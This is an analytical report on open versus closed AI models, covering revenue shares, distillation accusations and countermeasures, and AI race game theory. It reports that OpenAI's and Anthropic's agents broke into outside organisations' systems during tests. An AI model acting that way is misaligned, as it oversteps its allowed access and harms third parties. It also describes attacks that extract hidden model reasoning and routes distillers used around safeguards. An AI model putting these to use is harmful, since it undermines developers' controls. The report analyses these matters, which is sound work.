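When a product gets cheaper, people tend to buy more of whatever they use with it. A chip maker can therefore profit from free models. This explanation fits Nvidia and its Nemotron models well. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X, in July 2026, to share an open letter from 35 companies against excessive limits on open models. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which also signed the letter.

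Investors have not always expected open-weight models to help Nvidia. Its shares fell sharply on 27 January 2025, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) notes that press reports linked the fall to the release of DeepSeek R1 a week earlier. A model that needs fewer chips could reduce demand for them, at least until lower prices attract enough new users.

Alibaba has a similar motive, since it publishes Qwen weights and charges companies to run Qwen on its cloud service. IBM does the same with its Granite models. But other cloud companies can host Qwen too, so Alibaba earns money from the release only if customers prefer its service.

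Meta's open releases began partly by accident. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama weights to approved researchers and officials, and within about a week someone leaked them. Meta tried to have the copies taken down, then made Llama 2 openly downloadable in July. The company had entered the market late, and because it earns most of its money from advertising, it had little model-access revenue to protect.

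Outsiders soon improved on Llama. Qiu and colleagues cite two fine-tuned versions, Vicuna and Alpaca, that surpassed the original. Meta plans to keep Muse Wonder closed, so it apparently did not value that help enough to continue publishing its best work.

Outsiders have also built on Alibaba's Qwen models. In August 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of them, Xu and colleagues report. That count doesn't measure how much Alibaba gained. A developer cannot simply merge thousands of fine-tuned models into its next one, the way a software maintainer can add someone else's fix to the original program. It may learn more from outsiders' methods, or from their work on running the model cheaply.

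OpenAI's gpt-oss shows how a leading developer can release an open-weight model without giving up its lead. If rivals already have open-weight models about as good, another one helps them little, and OpenAI can reach customers who insist on running a model themselves. OpenAI has long cited the risk of misuse as a reason for keeping weights private. Björkegren reports another explanation from industry observers, who noted that the turn to secrecy came as models became commercially valuable. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because more capable models are both more dangerous and more profitable.

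Mistral AI entered late and was smaller than its American rivals. It has published weights for its Mistral Large model under a licence that restricts commercial use. Researchers can try the model for free, while businesses have to make a separate arrangement, so the release also works as advertising. Being based in Europe may help Mistral attract customers who want control over where their data goes. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical workloads.

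Chinese developers had to win over foreign customers who may not trust them with their data. Publishing the weights makes this easier, because customers can run the model on their own computers or rent it from an American cloud company. Fortune's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) lists low prices, easier fine-tuning and more assurance that business data will not be used to train a competing product among the models' attractions. But when customers rent the model from a cloud company, much of the money goes to that company. Some developers have started to charge more. On 16 August 2026, DeepSeek raised its price for output tokens by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first increase in list price for an open model, according to Mozilla.

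Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, compares openness to outsourcing because a company that opens its models leaves part of the work to others and may still influence those who build on them. Foster expects openness to remain important because competition for technological leadership drives it. The examples only partly support this prediction, since Meta and OpenAI have each closed their best models when they had something valuable to sell.

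### How much use, and how much money?

In July 2026 Mozilla estimated that open models do about a third of the world's AI work for about 4% of the revenue, though neither figure covers the whole world. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report*, the one-third figure is a share of tokens, and Mozilla's sources include OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many companies.

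The 4% matches an older study of OpenRouter, Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which examined the service's data on use and prices. MIT Sloan reports that closed models had close to 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and nearly 96% of its revenue from May to September 2025. Open models therefore had about 20% of the tokens and about 4% of the revenue. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same 20% share of tokens from Mozilla's report.

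Prices suggest that the 4% revenue share corresponds to a 20% share of tokens, not a third. If open models have 20% of the tokens and 4% of the revenue, closed models earn six times as much per token. That agrees with the average price difference in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, where Nagle summarises the study. If open models had a third of the tokens and 4% of the revenue, closed models would earn twelve times as much per token. Mozilla probably combined a newer usage figure with an older revenue figure.

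OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market in Nagle and Yue's study, and Nagle says it attracts people who like to switch between models. Its users also have unusual habits. In *State of AI*, which introduces a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, a16z asks why roleplay is so dominant. Press reports sometimes ignore these limits. Shah (2025), in *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*, presented a peak on OpenRouter as a share of worldwide use. These models averaged about 13% of OpenRouter use in 2025.

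Open-weight use grew quickly in 2026. The investor Tunguz tracks it on OpenRouter. Vercel, which runs a similar service for companies that build applications, published figures in its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) continues the series into August.

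| Service and measure | Date | Open-weight share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, tokens | May–September 2025 | About 20% | MIT Sloan |
| OpenRouter, revenue | May–September 2025 | About 4% | MIT Sloan |
| OpenRouter, tokens | Mid-2026 | 69% | Tunguz |
| Vercel, tokens | April 2026 | 11% | Vercel |
| Vercel, tokens | June 2026 | 29% | Vercel |
| Vercel, spending | June 2026 | Under 4% | Vercel |
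| Vercel, spending | July 2026 | 8.6% | Vercel |
| Vercel, tokens | 22 August 2026 | 62% | Constellation Research |

On Vercel in June, customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. The rise in spending in July came almost entirely from customers using models from Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Vercel describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a break from earlier open-weight models, which had gained volume but not revenue.

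Token counts exaggerate how many people prefer open-weight models, because one coding task can use as many tokens as many short questions combined. By number of requests, Google still led OpenRouter in July 2026 with 28.7%, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 20%, according to Business Standard (2026). DeepSeek overtook Google on that measure on 3 August. Data from OpenRouter and Vercel also exclude people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly, which makes open-weight models look more popular than they are. They exclude people who run models on their own machines too, which makes open-weight models look less popular.

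Other measures have different gaps. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1% of its customers that spend on AI paid for platforms serving open-source and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January. This figure counts each business equally, no matter how little it spends, and leaves out those that run downloaded models themselves. Meta reported nearly 350 million Llama downloads in 2024, but one user can download a model many times without running it, and a single copy can serve millions of people.

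In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Only 51% had put an open model into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames this on a lack of tools and support. Asked about the difficulties of using open models, 27% of developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing and 17% named poor performance.

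Krikorian argues that the money goes to the software around the model, which closed developers make expensive for customers to leave. Competition between hosts is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap, since no host of a published model can charge much more than it costs to run. A developer would therefore give up a lot of revenue by publishing its best model if it had many paying customers, but little if it had few.

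### How bond markets reacted to releases

Björkegren studied whether investors expect open and closed models to affect the economy differently. He looked at bond yields, the annual return investors get for lending to a government or company. In theory, long-term yields rise when people expect much faster growth or a catastrophe, because both give them less reason to save. Andrews and Farboodi had found in 2025 that yields on US government bonds fell around major AI releases, but nearly all the models in their sample were closed.

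Björkegren's sample has 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. He followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. For each day in that window, he used a regression to estimate the average change in yields compared with the general trend. The regression separates the effects of releases that were close together. He then added up the daily changes.

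Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open-weight ones. The two groups combined showed no effect distinguishable from zero. The difference did not seem to come from the models' test scores, their distance from the frontier or, among open-weight models, whether they were Chinese.

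The evidence is stronger for the fall around closed releases, and for the difference between the two groups, than for the rise around open-weight releases, which he could not distinguish from the trend in some of his checks. With only 47 releases, other economic news could also have coincided with one group more than the other by chance.

Björkegren suggests that open-weight models may lead more companies to invest in building and adapting AI, and so raise demand for credit. Investors may also expect the gains to go to different people. The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open-weight releases than around closed ones, but many of the differences were not statistically significant, and for Google and Amazon they reversed slightly when he included 2025.

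## Can closed developers stop others from learning from their models?

A closed developer keeps its model's weights private but sells the model's answers, and a rival can train another model on those answers, a practice called distillation. In 2026 Anthropic and the American government accused several Chinese developers of open-weight models of distilling covertly and on a very large scale. Closed developers have since made distillation harder, mainly by hiding their models' reasoning, but they cannot fully prevent it while they sell access to the public. Nobody has shown how much further behind open-weight models would be without it.

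### How distillation works

The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. The student's developer collects a large number of tasks, such as programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It throws out the bad replies, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. For a task x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

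L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to the token that the teacher actually produced. L falls as the student gets better at predicting the teacher's replies.

Replies that include the teacher's reasoning are especially useful, because a final answer leaves out most of the steps. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found examples of their use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times, November 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, and translated them with another OpenAI model. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

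A developer can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. This is useful when the developer has no other good way to score answers.

Distillation saves computing power because the teacher can find good solutions in fewer attempts than the student. Suppose the student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and the teacher solves it every second time. To get one correct solution, the student's developer needs about 1,000 attempts by its own model but only about two requests to the teacher. The developer also avoids repeating the failed experiments that went into building the teacher. But the student must already be a capable model, and training one still takes a lot of computing power.

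Some things transfer poorly from teacher to student. The student does not learn facts that the teacher's replies never mention, and if the teacher refuses a type of request, the data contains no direct examples of how to fulfil it. The student struggles with long tasks because its early mistakes lead to situations that the teacher's replies did not cover. The filters that a closed developer runs around its model do not transfer.

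### What Anthropic alleges

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies bought access from resellers that open accounts in bulk and replace each one that Anthropic closes.

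Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation.

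Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, added four companies and much larger numbers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May–July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May–July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
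| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

These counts do not show how much training data each company obtained. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by an American technology and security think tank, describes Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the February accusation to argue for chip controls. The papers Reuters found confirm that Chinese researchers train on American models' outputs, but not that companies did so covertly on the scale Anthropic describes.

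Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as their own models' work, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One came from a user who Anthropic believes had ties to the Chinese military and who thought Kimi was analysing his surveillance records. If this is true, someone who tests a model through its developer's service could unknowingly be measuring Claude. The security company Irregular avoided that problem by running Kimi K3 on its own machines.

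### The White House's case against Moonshot

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese actors of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 22 July he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he also said Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models.

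Moonshot denied the allegations, and several AI researchers questioned whether they were technically plausible, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). One reason for doubt is that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot must have done most of the training before it could use Fable. Another is that the 23 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to Moonshot would total 115 billion tokens even at 5,000 tokens each, while large models train on trillions. Moonshot could still have used Fable's replies in the last weeks of fine-tuning, which needs much less data.

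Anthropic's September report gives the White House little support on this point. It says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and the report's account of Moonshot does not mention Fable. It also says that only one distillation case involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and it describes such an attempt only in its account of Z.ai.

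Three American security agencies did repeat the claim about Fable that month. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) says that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. It also calls distillation the core of Chinese companies' development strategy. But the document contains mistakes. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. Its list for Moonshot includes the smaller gpt-oss model, which anyone may download and use.

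The Chinese government calls the accusations baseless, DW reports. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft. Unlike opening accounts with stolen cards, distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. Who owns the data in AI systems is also contentious, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*.

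### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's uneven results?

Kimi K3 did well on general tests but fell far behind the best closed models at building exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain the difference. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so data collected from Claude would contain few examples of that work. However, AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those filters off.

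Z.ai's experience shows that filters can hinder distillation. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

But the explanation does not fit Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2. If blocked answers left distilled models weak at cyberattacks, it should have trailed by more on cyber tasks than on others. CAISI instead found a lag of four months on cyber tasks and six overall. GLM-5.3 does not fit well either. In October, Anthropic cited a CAISI finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

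A model trained on harmless replies may also learn skills useful for attacks. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it learns from contain little about those subjects. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* raises the same possibility for ordinary programming and defensive security work. Both companies have an interest in stressing this danger, but it is plausible because building an exploit relies heavily on general programming skill.

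A simpler explanation is that exploit development is hard, and open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by more on hard tasks. Moonshot may also have put less effort into training for exploit development. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that much of Kimi's success came from talent, infrastructure and resources. Kimi K3's scores are consistent with any of these explanations.

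### Countermeasures and their costs

Closed developers look for groups of accounts that behave alike, close them all at once and ask suspicious customers to prove their identity. They also train classifiers, programs that sort requests, to recognise distillation attempts. Their most important measure is hiding the model's reasoning. Customers now see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic has restricted how they can edit a conversation to make the full text reappear.

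Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that these methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI ran automated attacks to recover its models' hidden reasoning. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones, so an attacker would need about 270 times as many attempts for each success.

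Both companies tested their own defences. Anthropic says it does not know how long its measures will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. The figures also mainly concern hidden reasoning, and a student model can still learn from the final answers, which remain on sale. Distillers can also buy conversations from resellers and apps that record their customers' exchanges with a model, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks. Those conversations often come from ordinary users, so the requests need not look suspicious.

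Measures against distillation also affect honest customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts its classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. A business that sends a million legitimate requests could have up to about 1,000 blocked. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, Clubic reports, and several developers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Customers who see only a summary of a model's reasoning also have less information for checking its answers.

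A related restriction angered AI researchers in June. When someone used Fable 5 for work on building advanced AI models, a less capable model answered instead, at first without notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, was among those who complained that this would slow AI development. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible, but kept the restriction. To hinder distillers, the NSA, CISA and FBI similarly recommend subtly altering the replies to suspicious requests. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it.

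### Selling access or keeping a lead

Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not available to the general public. Withholding a model therefore seems to protect it well, but the developer also loses sales.

Suppose a rival needs ten months to match a new model on its own, or six if it can distil the model throughout. A developer that sells access from the first day has six months of sales before the rival catches up. If the developer withholds the model for five months, the rival gets halfway on its own and needs three more months once sales begin. The rival then catches up after eight months, but the developer has had only three months of sales without an equal competitor. Withholding is worthwhile only if the developer values the two extra months of lead more than the lost sales, for example because it can use the model to build the next one. The lost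 revenue could also have paid for chips, so a long delay might weaken the developer's position later.

Withholding a model also reduces outside scrutiny. Customers and independent researchers find faults that a developer misses, but only people the developer invites can examine a withheld model. AISI and CAISI tested Mythos Preview before the public could use it, so some independent checking is still possible. Most other people have to rely on what the developer and its chosen testers publish.

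A developer can compromise by selling its strongest model only to customers it has checked, or by blocking the most dangerous uses. But turning away customers to prevent distillation may gain it little if a competitor sells similar abilities with weaker protection. When Z.ai found Fable too well protected, it moved to another American company's model. It also went back to Opus 4.6, so developers need to protect their older models too.

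### How much of the lag depends on distillation?

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

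The short lag is less surprising than the ratio of computing power suggests. American companies divide their chips among several competing developers and many customers, so no single model gets all of them. Followers can also use published research and avoid approaches that have already failed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July that distillation could bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. The measured lags are consistent with his claim, but also with many other explanations.

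Past test scores are also hard to interpret because, as SCSP says, they cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's general index that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns Anthropic has counted, though Chinese developers may have distilled American models earlier without anyone noticing.

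A controlled experiment would give better evidence. Researchers could use equal computing power to train copies of the same model with and without a teacher model's replies, then measure how many months of progress the replies added. In a similar internal study, OpenAI started each training run from the same student model and tested how much more cyber ability it gained from the teacher's exact reasoning than from what customers can normally see. The accused companies' training records would show how much distilled data they used.

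The restrictions of October 2026 may provide another test of how much distillation matters. If it matters as much as the American official believes, Chinese models whose fine-tuning starts after October should fall further behind, though data that their developers have already collected could delay the effect. The tighter limits on chip sales to China that Washington announced on 16 November could also lengthen the lag, but a shortage of chips should slow progress on most tasks. If the lag grew mainly in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, which the campaigns targeted, the loss of distillation would be the more likely cause.

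## Does openness make an AI race more or less dangerous?

Openness can make a race more dangerous by shrinking the leader's advantage, because a developer that is only slightly ahead cannot spend much time on safety without falling behind. It can also make a race safer if the losers expect to share in the winner's gains. In 2025 and 2026 the leading developers kept their best models closed, so a developer that fell behind could not count on sharing those gains. The pressure to take fewer precautions seems to have come mainly from other closed developers, although open-weight followers limited how long the leaders could slow down together.

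### Arms races and security dilemmas

An arms race is a contest in which each side speeds up or takes more risk because the other does. Two companies that release models quickly to meet customer demand are competing, but they are in an arms race only if each would slow down if the other did.

A security dilemma arises when one side's precautions look like threats to the other. Suppose a government builds an AI system to find flaws in its own networks. The same system could find flaws in a rival's, so the rival builds one too, and both may end up less secure. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that the winner of a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would also have to stop everyone else from getting it. A government that saw a rival about to win would therefore have reason to fear an attack.

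People use the word "race" for fast competition, for competition that reduces safety and for a slide towards armed conflict, but each can happen without the others. A developer can go faster by hiring more engineers instead of skipping tests. Developers can skip tests without bringing their countries closer to war, and states can come into conflict over AI even when their developers are careful. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) objects that the word also oversimplifies what the two countries want. Private investment drives AI in the US, while state planning drives it in China, which leads in AI for machines in the physical world. If the two countries have different goals, one country's success harms the other less.

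### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a game in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

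A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works. The term e, called "enmity" in the paper, measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the best team wins with safety

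s = Δ / e,

or with complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

The formula comes from comparing the second team's two options. To overtake, it has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, so its AI works with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ / e. If the leader were any more careful than that, the second team would do better by overtaking with a riskier AI.

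When e = 0.5, a leader with a large lead of 0.4 chooses safety 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. With a small lead of 0.1, the leader chooses safety 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader with the large lead chose a more careful 0.9, the second team could win with safety just under 0.5. It would then expect a payoff of about 0.5, compared with 0.45 for letting the leader win.

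The paper also calculates the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A larger μ makes skill matter more and cutting safety matter less. With μ = 1.5, e = 1 and public capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 52% with two teams to 75% with five, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability when there are more teams.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. With two teams and the same values, the chance of disaster is 25% if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 50% if each team knows only its own. Publishing weights lets rivals measure a model's abilities, but by these figures that adds little danger once developers know their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

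The game ends when one developer finishes first, while real developers release new models every few months. Only the winner can cause a disaster in the game, but in reality a follower's model can also do harm, and other people can misuse a published model. Precautions in the game only reduce the risk of disaster, whereas a real developer may also win customers by being careful. The finding most likely to hold outside the game is that how cautious a leader can be depends on how far ahead it is.

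### Smaller leads or less fear of losing

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examines how openness would affect an AI race. He uses "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and research as early as possible. Published weights reveal less than source code and research about how a developer built its model, but anyone who downloads them avoids the cost of training it.

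If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them come close to the frontier. Bostrom imagines that making a finished AI safe takes another six months. A leader that is eight months ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is three months ahead has to skip it or give up the lead. The same problem arises if safeguards make the AI run more slowly. Having more developers near the frontier also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

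But if developers and their backers expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race, they have less reason to put speed before safety and should find it easier to cooperate. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits for itself, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. Openness also lets outsiders examine a system's safety. Bostrom thinks this could help because developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability.

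Bostrom is less convinced that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. If developers build their systems from the same published design, the systems may all have the same flaw.

In the Armstrong game, openness would reduce both the leader's lead and the enmity between teams, meaning how much they fear losing to each other. The leader's safety depends on the ratio of lead to enmity. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.8. If openness cuts the lead to 0.1, enmity has to fall below 0.125 before the race becomes any safer. If enmity falls only to 0.25, the leader's safety drops to 0.4. In this game, openness therefore makes the race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

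Releases in 2025 and 2026 probably did not convince rivals that the winner of the race would share its most advanced system. Bostrom points out that a policy of openness cannot reassure rivals if the developer can reverse it. OpenAI and Meta have both reversed theirs. Most developers that publish their best models are followers, and their releases help other followers catch up but do not commit the leader to sharing its gains.

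A follower's release can still make winning less valuable, because customers who can get a slightly older model cheaply will pay less for the newest one. This reduces the commercial value of winning more than the military value. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this has an e close to 1, and access to six-month-old models would do little to lower it.

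The Armstrong game also assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its game, two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough compared with losing. If they fear it less and are nearly level in the race, both race. In some cases between these two, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same.

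A state with a clear lead may pause alone because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker state keeps racing for a small chance of overtaking it. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage. Openness therefore has opposing effects in this game too. It brings the states closer to level, which favours racing, but it can also shrink the winner's advantage, which favours pausing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

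### Did competition make developers less careful?

Anthropic's policy change fits the Armstrong game closely. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

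Anthropic's main justification was that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could force it to pause.

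Only the first of these reasons concerns competition, and it is a convenient one for a company that would lose revenue by pausing. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. By his account, the new policy spelled out an exception that already existed. Zvi, a commentator who follows the company closely, treats the change as a matter of trust in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, because Anthropic had given up a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous.

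AI developers paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 despite competition. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. OpenAI then paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

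OpenAI and Anthropic were each other's closest rivals, so the Armstrong game would predict little caution from either. However, the pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of each company's training, so the companies gave up little of any lead. The attacks had also given both companies evidence that their systems were hard to control and a strong reason to avoid another public failure. The pauses suggest that a competitor will accept a short delay after an accident, but they do not show that it would accept a long one as a precaution.

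*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by Anthropic's chief executive, called for a longer slowdown. Amodei argued that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, which slows it down little, but the measures that would do the most to slow progress depend on its rivals.

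Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Other companies then take more interest in that practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

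That effect is missing from the Armstrong game, where being careful never attracts anyone. The evidence for it comes mostly from Amodei himself, and companies can match a rival's promise more easily than they can keep it. Zvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

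Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If every developer held back unsafe models on its own, no agreement would be needed. But Meta was not the leader, so its delay does not show that a leader would give up its lead to do the same. Meta also has an interest in avoiding limits while it tries to catch up.

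### Closed rivals or open-weight ones?

In the Armstrong game, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, regardless of how close the third is. In 2026 the second team was another closed developer. Alberto describes OpenAI and Anthropic as dominating the frontier, while the best open-weight models trailed by four to eight months in most tests. When Anthropic warned in February that less responsible developers could take the lead, open-weight developers were too far behind to do so quickly.

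Open-weight developers were also a minor commercial threat for most of this period, because their models earned little. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The threat grew in 2026 as customers began to spend more on open-weight models, but closed rivals remained a greater threat to a company's sales.

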